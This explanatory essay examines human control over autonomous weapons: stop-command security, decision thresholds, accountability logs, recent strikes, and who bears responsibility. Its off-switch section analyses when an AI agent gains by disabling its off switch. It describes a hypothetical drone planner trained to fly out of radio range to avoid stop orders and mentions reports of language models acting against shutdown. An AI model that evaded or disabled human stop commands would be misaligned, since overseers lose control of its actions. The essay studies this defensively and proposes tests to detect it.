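The Tornado inquiry provides the best evidence for slowing down, since a short delay in firing would probably have saved the aircraft. But if the symbol had represented a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay might have killed the Patriot crew. Slower engagement is therefore easier to justify for a weapon that hunts tanks than for one that defends its own operators.

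Narrower missions leave fewer mistakes for someone to catch. The British inquiry thought that Patriot's criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Defense Science Board also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. These measures are attractive because they do not depend on anyone's alertness, but a narrow list of threats will fail against an enemy with an unexpected weapon.

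Staged alerts give people time to think between a warning and a shot. The standby launchers were a crude version of this. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, the extra stage contributed to the accident because an order to prepare also released the weapon. Designers can avoid this by giving each stage its own command.

Training has the most mixed record. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews that the system can be wrong, showed them how to question its classifications, and had them practise incidents like the ones in Iraq. But the Army did not lengthen the training much. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

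A more recent case suggests the danger of crews training too little together. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The ship had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Investigators blamed, among other things, a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", meaning that crew members did not challenge each other firmly enough. On 2 March 2026 a coalition partner's air defences shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait, according to Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026). New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* notes that both governments have acknowledged friendly fire, but that does not establish what part automation or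 training played, so it is too early to draw a similar lesson.

Waiting for another person's approval can also take too long. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from engaging anything without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. They fired no more missiles in that campaign. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for such a request, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and it was lucky that Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Hawley accepts that crews have to give the automation considerable freedom against a large salvo. Most of the human judgement then has to come earlier, when someone decides whether the threat justifies switching to automatic mode and whether friendly aircraft are clear of the area.

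## False stops, hostile interference and software that gains by running on

In 2003 the US Air Force's restriction on Patriot crews put a working air defence largely out of action without the enemy doing anything. An enemy who could forge stop commands could do the same to every platform that accepted them. If the enemy could block stop commands instead, the platforms would keep attacking after being told to stop, and the crew might not discover the problem until they needed the command to work.

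An enemy has a more obvious motive to forge a stop command than to block a real one. An army under attack by drones gains little by preventing their recall, unless the drones are heading for the attacker's own troops or for civilians whose deaths would embarrass the attacker. Most blocking of stop commands would probably be a side effect of ordinary jamming.

### Protecting the stop channel

False stops also happen without an enemy. Inadvertent terminations ended the flights of a Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone, in March 1999 and a Strategic Target System rocket in November 2001. According to NASA's *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, these accidents helped start a programme for encrypted stop commands. The systems in common use were "secure, but not encrypted". One of them sent each command as an eleven-character pattern of tones, and without encryption a receiver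 has little way of telling a genuine pattern from a copy.

According to NASA, a message in the newer system identifies the range, the transmitter and the intended receivers. It also carries a check on the integrity of the link and a counter tied to the transmitter, which lets a receiver reject a recording of an old order. The system encrypts the message with Triple DES, which is now outdated. A platform that stays in service for decades will need new encryption methods as well as new keys.

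A computer can authenticate a message in a tiny fraction of a second, but the surrounding procedures can take much longer. If a second person needs ten seconds to approve each stop, a gun firing 75 rounds a second could fire 750 more before it stops. Authentication also makes the stop less likely to work when needed. If radio noise spoils one message in twenty, and affects each message independently, sending the order three times reduces the failure rate to one in 8,000, but repeating the order does not help if the key has expired.

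Backup receivers can make false stops or missed stops rarer, depending on how designers connect them. Suppose each receiver misses 1% of genuine stop orders and falsely registers a stop on 0.1% of missions, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Misses a genuine order | Stops falsely |
|---|---|---|
| One receiver | 1% | 0.1% |
| Two receivers, either can stop the platform | 0.01% | 0.2% |
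| Two receivers, both must agree | 2% | 0.0001% |
| Three receivers, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

Three receivers do better than one on both counts, but they add weight and cost. The gain depends on the receivers failing independently, and an enemy will try to make them fail together. One jammer can block all three if they share a frequency, and an enemy who steals one key can send false commands to all three if they share it. A separate channel therefore needs its own frequency, keys and battery.

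Switching to a backup transmitter can give an attacker a chance to interfere. US launch rules reproduced by CustomsMobile forbid any switch between transmitters that interrupts the signal long enough for an unauthorised transmitter to capture the vehicle's receiver. They also require a power margin of 12 decibels, or about sixteen times the power density. A stronger signal is harder to drown out, but on a battlefield it also makes the transmitter easier to find.

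Another approach is to do without a radio command. According to UNOOSA (2019), the United Nations office for outer space, a self-contained autonomous flight termination system on board a rocket applies preset rules to satellite and inertial navigation data to decide whether to destroy the rocket. An enemy cannot forge a command that the system cannot receive, but can still try to falsify its satellite data. The operator also can no longer stop the vehicle for a reason that the rules don't cover.

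Anti-tamper design makes it harder for an enemy who captures a platform or its parts to extract the keys or alter the software, for example by erasing the memory when someone opens the case. Rough handling or a clumsy repair might also trigger the erasure and leave the platform unable to authenticate its own side's orders. Giving each drone in a swarm a different key limits the damage from a capture, but stopping the whole swarm with a single order then requires a shared key, which the enemy could extract from any captured drone.

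The Department of Defense requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the consequences of an unintended engagement or of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The 2012 version of its directive referred instead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The newer wording better covers an enemy who blocks a stop command, since that enemy interferes with the weapon without gaining control of it.

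### When to stop under uncertainty

A crew with a secure, working stop command still has to decide when to use it. Let p be the probability that the system is malfunctioning, H the harm if a malfunctioning system runs on, and M the loss if the crew stops a sound one. Letting the system run has an expected cost of pH, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)M. The crew should stop it when

pH > (1 − p)M, which means p > M / (H + M)

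If H is 9 and M is 1, the threshold is 1/10. A crew that stops the system when the probability is just over 10% makes the right decision each time, even though almost nine in ten of those stops will be false. A commander who reprimands crews for every false stop would teach them to wait too long.

When a ship comes under missile attack, stopping its gun becomes much more dangerous. If M rises from 1 to 9 while H stays the same, the threshold rises to 50%. If M rises to 36, the threshold reaches 80%, and the commander should let the gun fire even if it is probably malfunctioning, as long as the probability is below that level. A commander who stops the gun later under attack isn't necessarily being reckless, because the same rule can justify the delay. The Department of Defense's definition of minimising failure allows the same trade-off, since it leaves room for meeting the mission.

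M mostly represents the commander's own crew, while H may represent civilians or friendly pilots whom the commander can't see, so a commander under fire can easily overestimate M and underestimate H. Militaries could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on rough thresholds for different situations. The law of war would still limit what they could agree to, and the duty to call off an unlawful attack would apply however large M is.

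Estimating p is also difficult, since malfunctions are rare. Suppose one mission in 1,000 involves a dangerous malfunction, and an alarm detects 90% of these but also sounds on 1% of sound missions. When it sounds, the probability of a malfunction is only about 8%:

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

This is below the 10% threshold, so the alarm alone does not justify a stop. A second alarm with the same error rates would raise the probability to about 89%, if its errors were independent of the first. An enemy can also weaken the safeguard without touching the stop channel, by using decoys to trigger false alarms. If decoys set off the first alarm on 10% of missions where nothing is wrong, the probability after that alarm falls below 1%, and the crew has good reason to ignore it.

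Weaker evidence can justify a milder stop. If the loss from holding fire for a few seconds is only 0.1 and the pause prevents the same harm, the threshold falls to about 1.1%, and the first alarm is enough. The crew can use the pause to look for better evidence before deciding on anything more drastic.

Time pressure has the opposite effect, because it forces people to decide while p is still uncertain. Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* reports that in conventional rocket launches, the time needed to send a destruct command left safety officers only about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, so they could destroy a sound rocket by mistake. When H includes a town under the flight path and M is one rocket, it is usually better to risk that mistake than to let a faulty rocket fly on.

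If a stop command fails equally often on sound and malfunctioning systems, the threshold stays the same, because the failures reduce the expected benefit of stopping a malfunctioning system and the expected harm of stopping a sound one by the same proportion. But a fault may also make the stop command less reliable. If the command always stops a sound system but stops a malfunctioning one only half the time, the threshold in the first example rises from 10% to about 18%.

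### The off-switch game

So far the system has had no influence over whether the crew can stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies what happens when it does. In the game, a robot considering an action moves first and has three options. It can act immediately and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero. The robot aims to produce as much value as possible for the human, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to them.

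Say the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately yields 4 on average:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

A perfect overseer would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring yields 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, even without a rule requiring it to obey. The human's decision gives the robot information about what the human values, and that information is worth 4.

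Now let the overseer make mistakes at a rate e, both by stopping good actions and by allowing bad ones. Deferring then yields

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

Deferring yields more than acting, which yields 4, only while e is below one third. If the overseer decides by tossing a coin, e is one half and deferring yields only 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a random stop to a lightning strike, because it doesn't depend on whether the action is good.

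The more confident the robot is that its action is good, the less human error it takes to make deferring worse than acting. If the chance of a bad outcome falls from 20% to 5%, acting yields 8.5 and deferring yields 9.5 − 10.5e, so deferring is better only while e is below about 9.5%. If the robot is certain that the action is good, any human error makes deferring worse. This is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain would bypass a competent adult for the same reason.

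The robot's uncertainty has to match the evidence, so designers cannot solve this problem by making it as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain will keep asking and be too inefficient to be useful.

The result also depends on the robot treating the human's choice as useful information. Neth (2025) objects in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI agent might not value learning, or might value it without being certain to learn what people prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human is the only source of information about the objective in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

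A more worrying problem for weapons is that the machine may have information the human lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant helps someone delete files. The human knows which of two operating systems, one older and one newer, the computer runs, and the assistant knows which of them its code will work on. If the assistant always asks before running the code, their average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about code for the newer system and runs code for the older one without asking, because a mistake with the older code does little damage. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses the human, even though the human is perfectly rational and both have the same goal. Giving the human more information can even make the assistant defer less.

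A crew watching a blurred video feed may be in a similar position if the munition has better sensors. But the game assumes that the machine's objective is correct, or at least matches the human's. That is a large assumption to make about a weapon, so there is good reason to keep the stop command even where bypassing it would raise the average score.

### When the argument applies to weapons

Most fielded weapons are not agents of this kind. Neither the Phalanx nor a typical loitering munition models its operator or plans around the stop command. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) makes the same point about MuZero, a game-playing program that has no model of people shutting it down and could not prevent them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. If such a weapon does not stop on command, the cause is a fault, a design choice or enemy interference.

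The argument begins to apply when a system's planning accounts for a possible stop, the system scores better on its objective if it keeps running, and some of its available actions affect whether the stop works. None of this requires consciousness or an instinct for survival. For example, developers might train a drone's flight planner in simulation, rewarding it for each target destroyed, while simulated operators call off some of the attacks. Flights behind hills, where the radio fails, would destroy more targets because the operators' orders would not get through, and training could reinforce those routes. The planner would then have learned to avoid being stopped, although nobody had programmed it to, and its behavior might look like a preference for flying low.

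Thornley proves that, under stated conditions, agents that prefer their shutdown button to remain unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. More patient agents will give up more now to avoid a shutdown later. This would matter more for a platform that plans a weeks-long patrol than for a munition with ten minutes of fuel.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that such theorems show dangerous systems would be hard to shut down. A request to stop is evidence that continuing would do harm, so a system that gives weight to human wishes may comply even if it would otherwise have kept running. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would like to eat something foul but drops it when told to. The argument is persuasive for a system with that kind of objective, but it doesn't apply to the flight planner, which is rewarded only for destroyed targets. Researchers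 have found that some language models sometimes act against shutdown, but Thorstad cautions that the evidence is still very limited.

Developers could try to remove the software's incentive to keep running. Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad discusses, trained simple simulated agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Thorstad objects that this wastes useful opportunities. In one example, pressing a button extends an agent's run from two steps to five, giving it time to collect more coins, but an agent trained this way would press it only about half the time. Commanders would be reluctant to accept a munition that ended half its searches early for no reason.

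For a weapon, it seems simpler to put the stop outside the planner's control, with a separate receiver that can disarm the warhead whatever the planner computes. Developers can also exclude called-off attacks from the training score, but this removes the incentive to avoid a stop order only if they also discount attacks carried out beyond radio range. The planner can still fly the receiver out of radio range. Testers should therefore check whether the drone loses contact more often on missions where an operator is likely to call off the attack. If the drone has no incentive to avoid the order, it should show no such pattern once testers allow for terrain and jamming.

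## Accountability logs: what they record and what they can prove

Testers can look for such a pattern only if they know when and where each drone lost contact and what its crew was about to do. Investigators need much the same information after a wrongful strike, and an accountability log is meant to provide it. Lawmakers have begun to ask for such records. The HALO Act in the United States, for example, has a record-keeping clause.

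### What a useful log contains

| Field | What to record | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time and position | Both values, with their estimated errors | Whether the platform was where its software placed it |
| Sensor input | Video or radar data, at least around each decision | What was there to see |
| Software and model version | The exact programs, model and settings | Whether other platforms have the same fault |
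| Candidate targets | Every object the software considered, with its confidence score | Whether the software switched targets |
| Limits in force | Boundary, time limit and permitted targets | Whether the platform broke a limit or kept to a bad one |
| Orders | Sender, wording, time sent and time received | What people wanted the platform to do |
| Approvals | The person's identity, what the screen displayed, and for how long | Who approved the attack, and on what information |
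| Stop commands | Times of sending, receipt, authentication and execution | Which stage of the stop failed |
| Link status | Signal strength and time of the last valid message | Whether anyone could have intervened |
| Effect | Point of impact, state of the warhead, later images | Whether the weapon hit what it aimed at |

Two of these fields are easy to specify badly. If the list of candidates leaves out the objects that the software rejected, nobody will learn, for example, that the software scored a tank at 0.62 and the bus beside it at 0.60. If a crew of six shares one console account, an approval entry doesn't identify which of them gave the approval, so each person needs their own card or key.

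The control station can record the orders, the approvals and its own side of each stop command, so those entries survive even if the platform does not return. All other entries are first recorded on the platform.

### How much data a flight produces

Video takes up most of the space. At 5 megabits per second, a ten-hour flight produces 22.5 gigabytes:

5 Mbit/s × 36,000 s ÷ 8 = 22,500 MB

A decision record containing the other fields might take one kilobyte. Ten records a second add up to 360 megabytes over the flight, less than 2% of the size of the video. A link of about 80 kilobits per second can send them as the platform produces them. A cheap memory card can hold both the records and the video, so storage is not much of an obstacle, even on a small drone.

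Recovering the data is harder than storing it. If a loitering munition loses its link at minute 40 and strikes a tank at minute 90, the control station has decision records for only the first 40 minutes. The records for the remaining 50 minutes take up only 30 megabytes, but they exist only on board, and the explosion will probably destroy them. An armoured recorder might survive, but it would add weight that a small munition can hardly carry, and the enemy may find it first.

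If its link is working, the munition could send a still image of its target just before diving. A 50-kilobyte image takes five seconds to send at 80 kilobits per second if nothing else is using the link. But transmitting helps an enemy locate the platform, and fifty drones sending decision records together need 4 megabits per second, almost as much as one video feed.

### Keeping the log trustworthy

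An investigator comparing two logs needs to know that their clocks agree. Platforms usually take the time from satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam. Without that signal, a cheap quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million will be wrong by 0.72 seconds after ten hours, and a gun firing 75 rounds a second can fire 54 rounds in that time. If the console's log puts the stop order half a second before the burst, the investigator cannot tell whether the gun fired after receiving it. Numbering the messages helps, because the gun can then record that message 812 arrived after round 40, whatever the clocks showed.

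The next risk is that someone edits the log afterwards. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and changing even one character almost certainly gives a different one. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash. These three entries have invented hashes, shortened to four characters:

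| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10, software proposes target 7, confidence 0.91 | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | 14:02:12, Captain Lee approves target 7 | a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | 14:02:19, stop command arrives after weapon release | 7c09 | e2d8 |

Suppose someone later changes the time of the approval to 14:02:18, so that the captain seems to have thought for eight seconds instead of two. Entry 2 then gives a different hash, say 51b3, which does not match the stored hash, 7c09. If the forger replaces the stored hash too, entry 3's hash no longer matches, because it was computed using 7c09. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute the hash of every later entry.

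Anyone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and quickly recompute every later hash, so the chain protects the log only if somebody else holds a copy of a recent hash. A hash is usually 32 bytes, short enough for a platform to send one every minute over a very poor link. The copy also reveals when someone has deleted the last few entries, because the shortened chain would otherwise look complete. These measures do not make an entry accurate, and if the classifier mistakes a bus for a tank, the chain preserves that error.

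Write-once storage protects log entries by physically or electronically preventing anyone from overwriting them. The unit that carried out a strike should not have the only copy, for the same reason that test ranges keep the termination console away from the project team. Investigators also need the decryption keys, the software to read the files and the clearance to see them. Militaries have good reason to classify the records, because an enemy could use a log of what a sensor can recognise to learn how to hide from it. It would be sensible to give the full log to a cleared investigator outside the chain of command, and to publish the findings without the sensor details.

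### Why an output is not an explanation

A complete log can show that a neural network scored an object as a tank with confidence 0.91, but not why. For the classifier that relied on snow to recognise wolves, a log would have recorded the high scores but not the reliance on snow. A score of 0.91 is a reliable probability only if testers have checked, in conditions like those of the mission, that about 91% of objects with that score are tanks.

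Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes many AI-enabled weapons as black boxes whose choices nobody can fully predict or explain in advance. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that this opacity would make it hard to hold individual operators or developers accountable.

The objection is strong against a log that contains only scores. If investigators also have the exact model and the original sensor data, they can rerun the decision, then blank out parts of the picture and see when the score changes. If the "tank" disappears when they cover a patch of shadow, they have learned that the network was responding to the shadow. They cannot rerun a soldier's split-second decision, and the soldier's account of it may also be wrong. But the method requires the video as well as the one-kilobyte records, and it does not show that the designers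 should have foreseen what the network responded to.

### What an approval proves

An approval entry proves that somebody pressed a button, but not that they reviewed the target carefully. An operator who approves 180 targets in an hour has an average of 20 seconds for each, including the time to bring up the next one, yet the log may show nothing wrong with any of the approvals.

The best-known allegation of this kind concerns Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts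 must examine each target independently. A log of how long each file was open and what the analyst looked at would do much to settle this dispute.

In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that Israel and the United States formally let people approve or veto each AI-generated target, but under conditions that make real control unlikely. They cite Utrecht professor Jessica Dorsey's estimate that only about 90% of the targets identified in Gaza were legitimate.

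If a system is right nine times in ten, 180 proposals contain about 18 mistakes on average. The chance that all 180 are right is about one in 170 million, if the errors are independent:

0.9¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.000000006

An operator who approves every one of them has therefore almost certainly missed some mistakes. A long run of approvals can be good evidence that nobody was checking effectively, although a single approval is very little evidence about the operator's judgement.

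Crews who know that investigators check viewing times can leave each file open for a minute without reading it. A better test would insert known false targets into the queue, as airports do with images of fake weapons in baggage scans, and log how many the operators reject. Designers would have to ensure that the system could never pass an approved false target to a weapon, so this test may be safer in exercises than in live operations.

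### The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia

Investigators had to work from debris to establish how the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 was guided. They concluded that it was guided entirely by AI (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Ukrainian air defence commanders suspected autonomy because the Russian drones had no antennas and carried small Nvidia computers. The computer from the drone used in the attack was not encrypted, so officials could examine the terrain images it used to navigate and the code that defined its targets, such as propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

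The deaths are well established, and Nvidia confirmed the computer model from photographs. But the photographs show computers from two other drones that did not explode. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The account of what that drone contained comes from Ukrainian officials, who had the best access to the wreckage but also represent a party to the war.

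The evidence for autonomy varies in strength. A drone without an antenna has no radio pilot, but it could be flying to stored coordinates. The target code is better evidence, because a drone that only follows coordinates wouldn't need it. But the code only shows what the software could do and doesn't record what it did that afternoon. Kramer's sources think the drone "most likely" chose propane tanks near the petrol station. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone hit a wall on its approach, so there is no impact on the tanks to confirm the choice.

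The drone may have crashed before selecting anything. A timestamped list of candidate targets would show whether it had. If the list was empty when the drone hit the wall, the immediate cause was a navigation failure, and the same people could have died even if the drone had been flying to fixed coordinates.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that nobody can verify what drones saw or targeted on jammed missions, even after they strike. This seems slightly too strong, given how much the Ukrainians recovered, but they could do so only because the computer was unencrypted. The anti-tamper measures that protect a drone's keys would also have kept the Ukrainians from reading its code. A well-protected log is useful mainly to the state that owns the weapon, so outside investigators will usually need that state's cooperation.

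### What part AI played in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people. At least 123 were children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Egypt Independent reported that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. People had put the site on the target list, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon system. If the missiles flew where they were sent, an onboard log would have recorded a success, because the mistake was in the information that people and software used beforehand.

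The Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times relies largely on anonymous officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show walls separating it from the base by 2017 and play markings by 2018. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Before the attack, the site went into Maven, Palantir's targeting software, with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

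Reporting from several outlets supports this outline, though the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The role of AI is more disputed. Representatives Jacobs, Ansari and Crow asked the Department of Defense whether it had used Maven to identify the school and whether a person had verified the target.

Published accounts conflict over whether AI identified the school, partly because "identify" can mean several things. Küsters and Conradie wrote in April that it appeared increasingly certain that Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven, had identified the school. But The New York Times (2026) had reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets, although it works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* calls the early speculation about AI wrong. On Bloomberg's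 account, people had misclassified the site years before Maven processed it, so the software did not create the target but may have helped raise its priority. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that nothing reported so far establishes that an AI system decided on the attack by itself.

A log could settle several narrower disputes, including whether Maven warned anybody. Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag stale information, according to the Los Angeles Times, but Palantir denies that it was responsible for identifying such deficiencies. After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the underlying intelligence, which suggests that the earlier version did less. Yet a July letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026) cites reporting that the system did contain warnings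 about dated intelligence and that people ignored them for "expediency". A record of each warning, who saw it and how they responded would show which account is correct.

The satellite imagery is also in dispute. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a report that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. That imagery would date from about 2019, after the walls and play markings had appeared. Either the reported age is wrong, the image was poor, or somebody overlooked what it showed. The log should record the image's date and source next to the target.

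Approvals would be the least informative entries. According to Senator Kaine's office, the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target after the analyst raised concerns. If the database recorded those reviews, it would contain a series of approvals by people working from the same wrong classification.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, but staff had prepared many of the targets beforehand, so this pace does not show how long anyone spent on the school. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had used Maven to cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Only a record of how long staff viewed each target would show how much checking remained.

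The case also shows that militaries need to keep such records for many years. The analyst's note was about seven years old when the missiles struck, so a system that deleted entries after five years would have erased it. A reasonable rule would be to keep everything about a site for as long as it remains a possible target, and for some years after any strike.

Getting access to logs is at least as hard as retaining them. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, Mike Rogers, the chair of the House Armed Services Committee, says he is already busy and is "not looking for detail like that". The inquiry into the strike was still unpublished in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus could therefore say only that he believed a person had made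 the final decision.

### Full log, partial log, no log

Investigators have a full log for the munition that struck at minute ninety if they recover its onboard recorder as well as the control station's records. If they have only the station's records, the log is partial and includes nothing from the munition after minute forty.

| Question | Full log | Partial log | No log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the search, and within what limits? | Clear | Clear | Depends on testimony and written orders |
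| Did the munition choose the tank itself? | Clear | Likely, if nobody had selected the tank by minute forty | Only an inference from wreckage |
| Did it keep to its limits? | Clear, if its position data were sound | Unknown after minute forty, apart from where and when it struck | The place and time of impact give a partial answer |
| Did anyone try to stop it? | Clear, including whether the order arrived | Clear that the crew sent an order, but not whether it arrived | Depends on testimony |
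| Could its sensors see civilians? | Clear, if the video survived | Unknown | Unknown, unless another camera filmed the area |
| Why did the classifier accept the target? | Partly, by replaying the decision | Only from general tests of the same version | Unknown |
| Did the commander exercise judgement at launch? | Viewing times and past approvals give some evidence | The same evidence | Depends on testimony |

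The partial log provides nearly as much evidence as the full one of what people ordered and approved, but much less of what the munition detected and did. Militaries can therefore preserve much of the evidence about people cheaply by protecting the control station's records. Evidence about the munition's last fifty minutes requires a recorder that survives the explosion or a link that keeps working despite the jamming. Without either, investigators would have to judge the launch mainly on what the commander knew beforehand about the weapon, the area and the likely loss of contact.

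## Which people answer for what an autonomous weapon does

A log can record who launched a weapon and what its software did, but investigators still have to decide who deserves the blame. Some philosophers think a sufficiently autonomous weapon may cause harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible, which they call a responsibility gap. The best-known argument for such a gap is in Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007).

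### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, flown by an advanced AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The AI does this deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a malfunction or confused orders. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial when the pilot is an AI.

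He starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives have a right to know who killed them and why. He accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame, so his premise excludes only weapons that typically leave nobody to answer for the deaths they cause.

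Sparrow then considers three candidates for blame, starting with the programmers. Blaming them would be fair if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If the weapon also learns from experience, it may make choices they could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their adult children do.

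The commanding officer accepts a risk by sending the weapon into action, just as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for a weapon that is merely unpredictable but fails for one that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions but don't determine them.

The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment and that punishment requires suffering, so scrapping a machine that cannot suffer would not punish it. If a machine could suffer in the relevant way, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would still put a person at risk.

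In "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to bear full responsibility. He argues that using autonomous weapons is therefore unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Sparrow's argument does not cover all autonomous weapons. In 2007 he regarded those existing at the time as similar to other long-range weapons that may go astray, and a munition that matches camera images to a stored type of tank seems to belong with them. But he also saw a version of the problem of assigning responsibility wherever a person makes the final decision while relying on a machine's assessment of the situation, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

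### Replies to the argument

The most direct reply is that launching an unpredictable weapon is itself culpable. A commander who launches one near a town, aware that nobody can foresee what it will attack, knowingly endangers the people there. If the commander doesn't know this because nobody tested the weapon properly, whoever neglected the testing is to blame. In both cases, the person is to blame for their conduct before the attack.

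This reply does not cover every case. A well-tested weapon, used within sensible limits, may still kill a family through an error that nobody could have foreseen. A shell with a hidden flaw may do the same, and Sparrow accepts accidents of that kind, so the disagreement depends largely on whether such errors would be rare or typical. The blame also does not match the harm, because the commander is guilty of taking a risk, not of deciding to kill those particular people, and relatives may find that inadequate after a massacre.

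In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. This fits how militaries use weapons, since different people buy, test, set limits on and launch them. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also finds Sparrow's argument flawed and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept most of Sparrow's premises but propose a "blank check". Before a military deploys the weapons, a senior figure such as a president or general would publicly agree to take the blame and punishment for whatever they did, even if the agreement were that person's only causal link to what happened. Champagne and Tonkens compare this to a ship's captain, whose job includes answering for lower-ranking officers. They do not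 endorse the weapons, and they conclude that a military should not deploy them if nobody is willing to sign.

Consent makes the choice of person less arbitrary, but it doesn't make that person guilty. A court would not let a volunteer serve a murderer's sentence. The consent may also be less free than it looks, because Champagne and Tonkens would make signing a non-negotiable condition of holding the office. Their proposal is more convincing as a rule about who has to explain a disaster and resign over it than about who goes to prison.

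### What each legal route has to prove

IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to the legal side of this debate. It recommends legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might fill the gap. Four routes matter most, and each requires different proof.

**The individual's own crime.** Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, prosecutors normally have to prove that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. Additional Protocol I may set a lower standard. It makes certain "wilful" attacks on civilians grave breaches, and the ICRC's commentary interprets "wilful" to include recklessness,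 which means knowingly accepting the danger. Ordinary negligence is not enough, although national military law may punish it as a lesser offence such as dereliction of duty.

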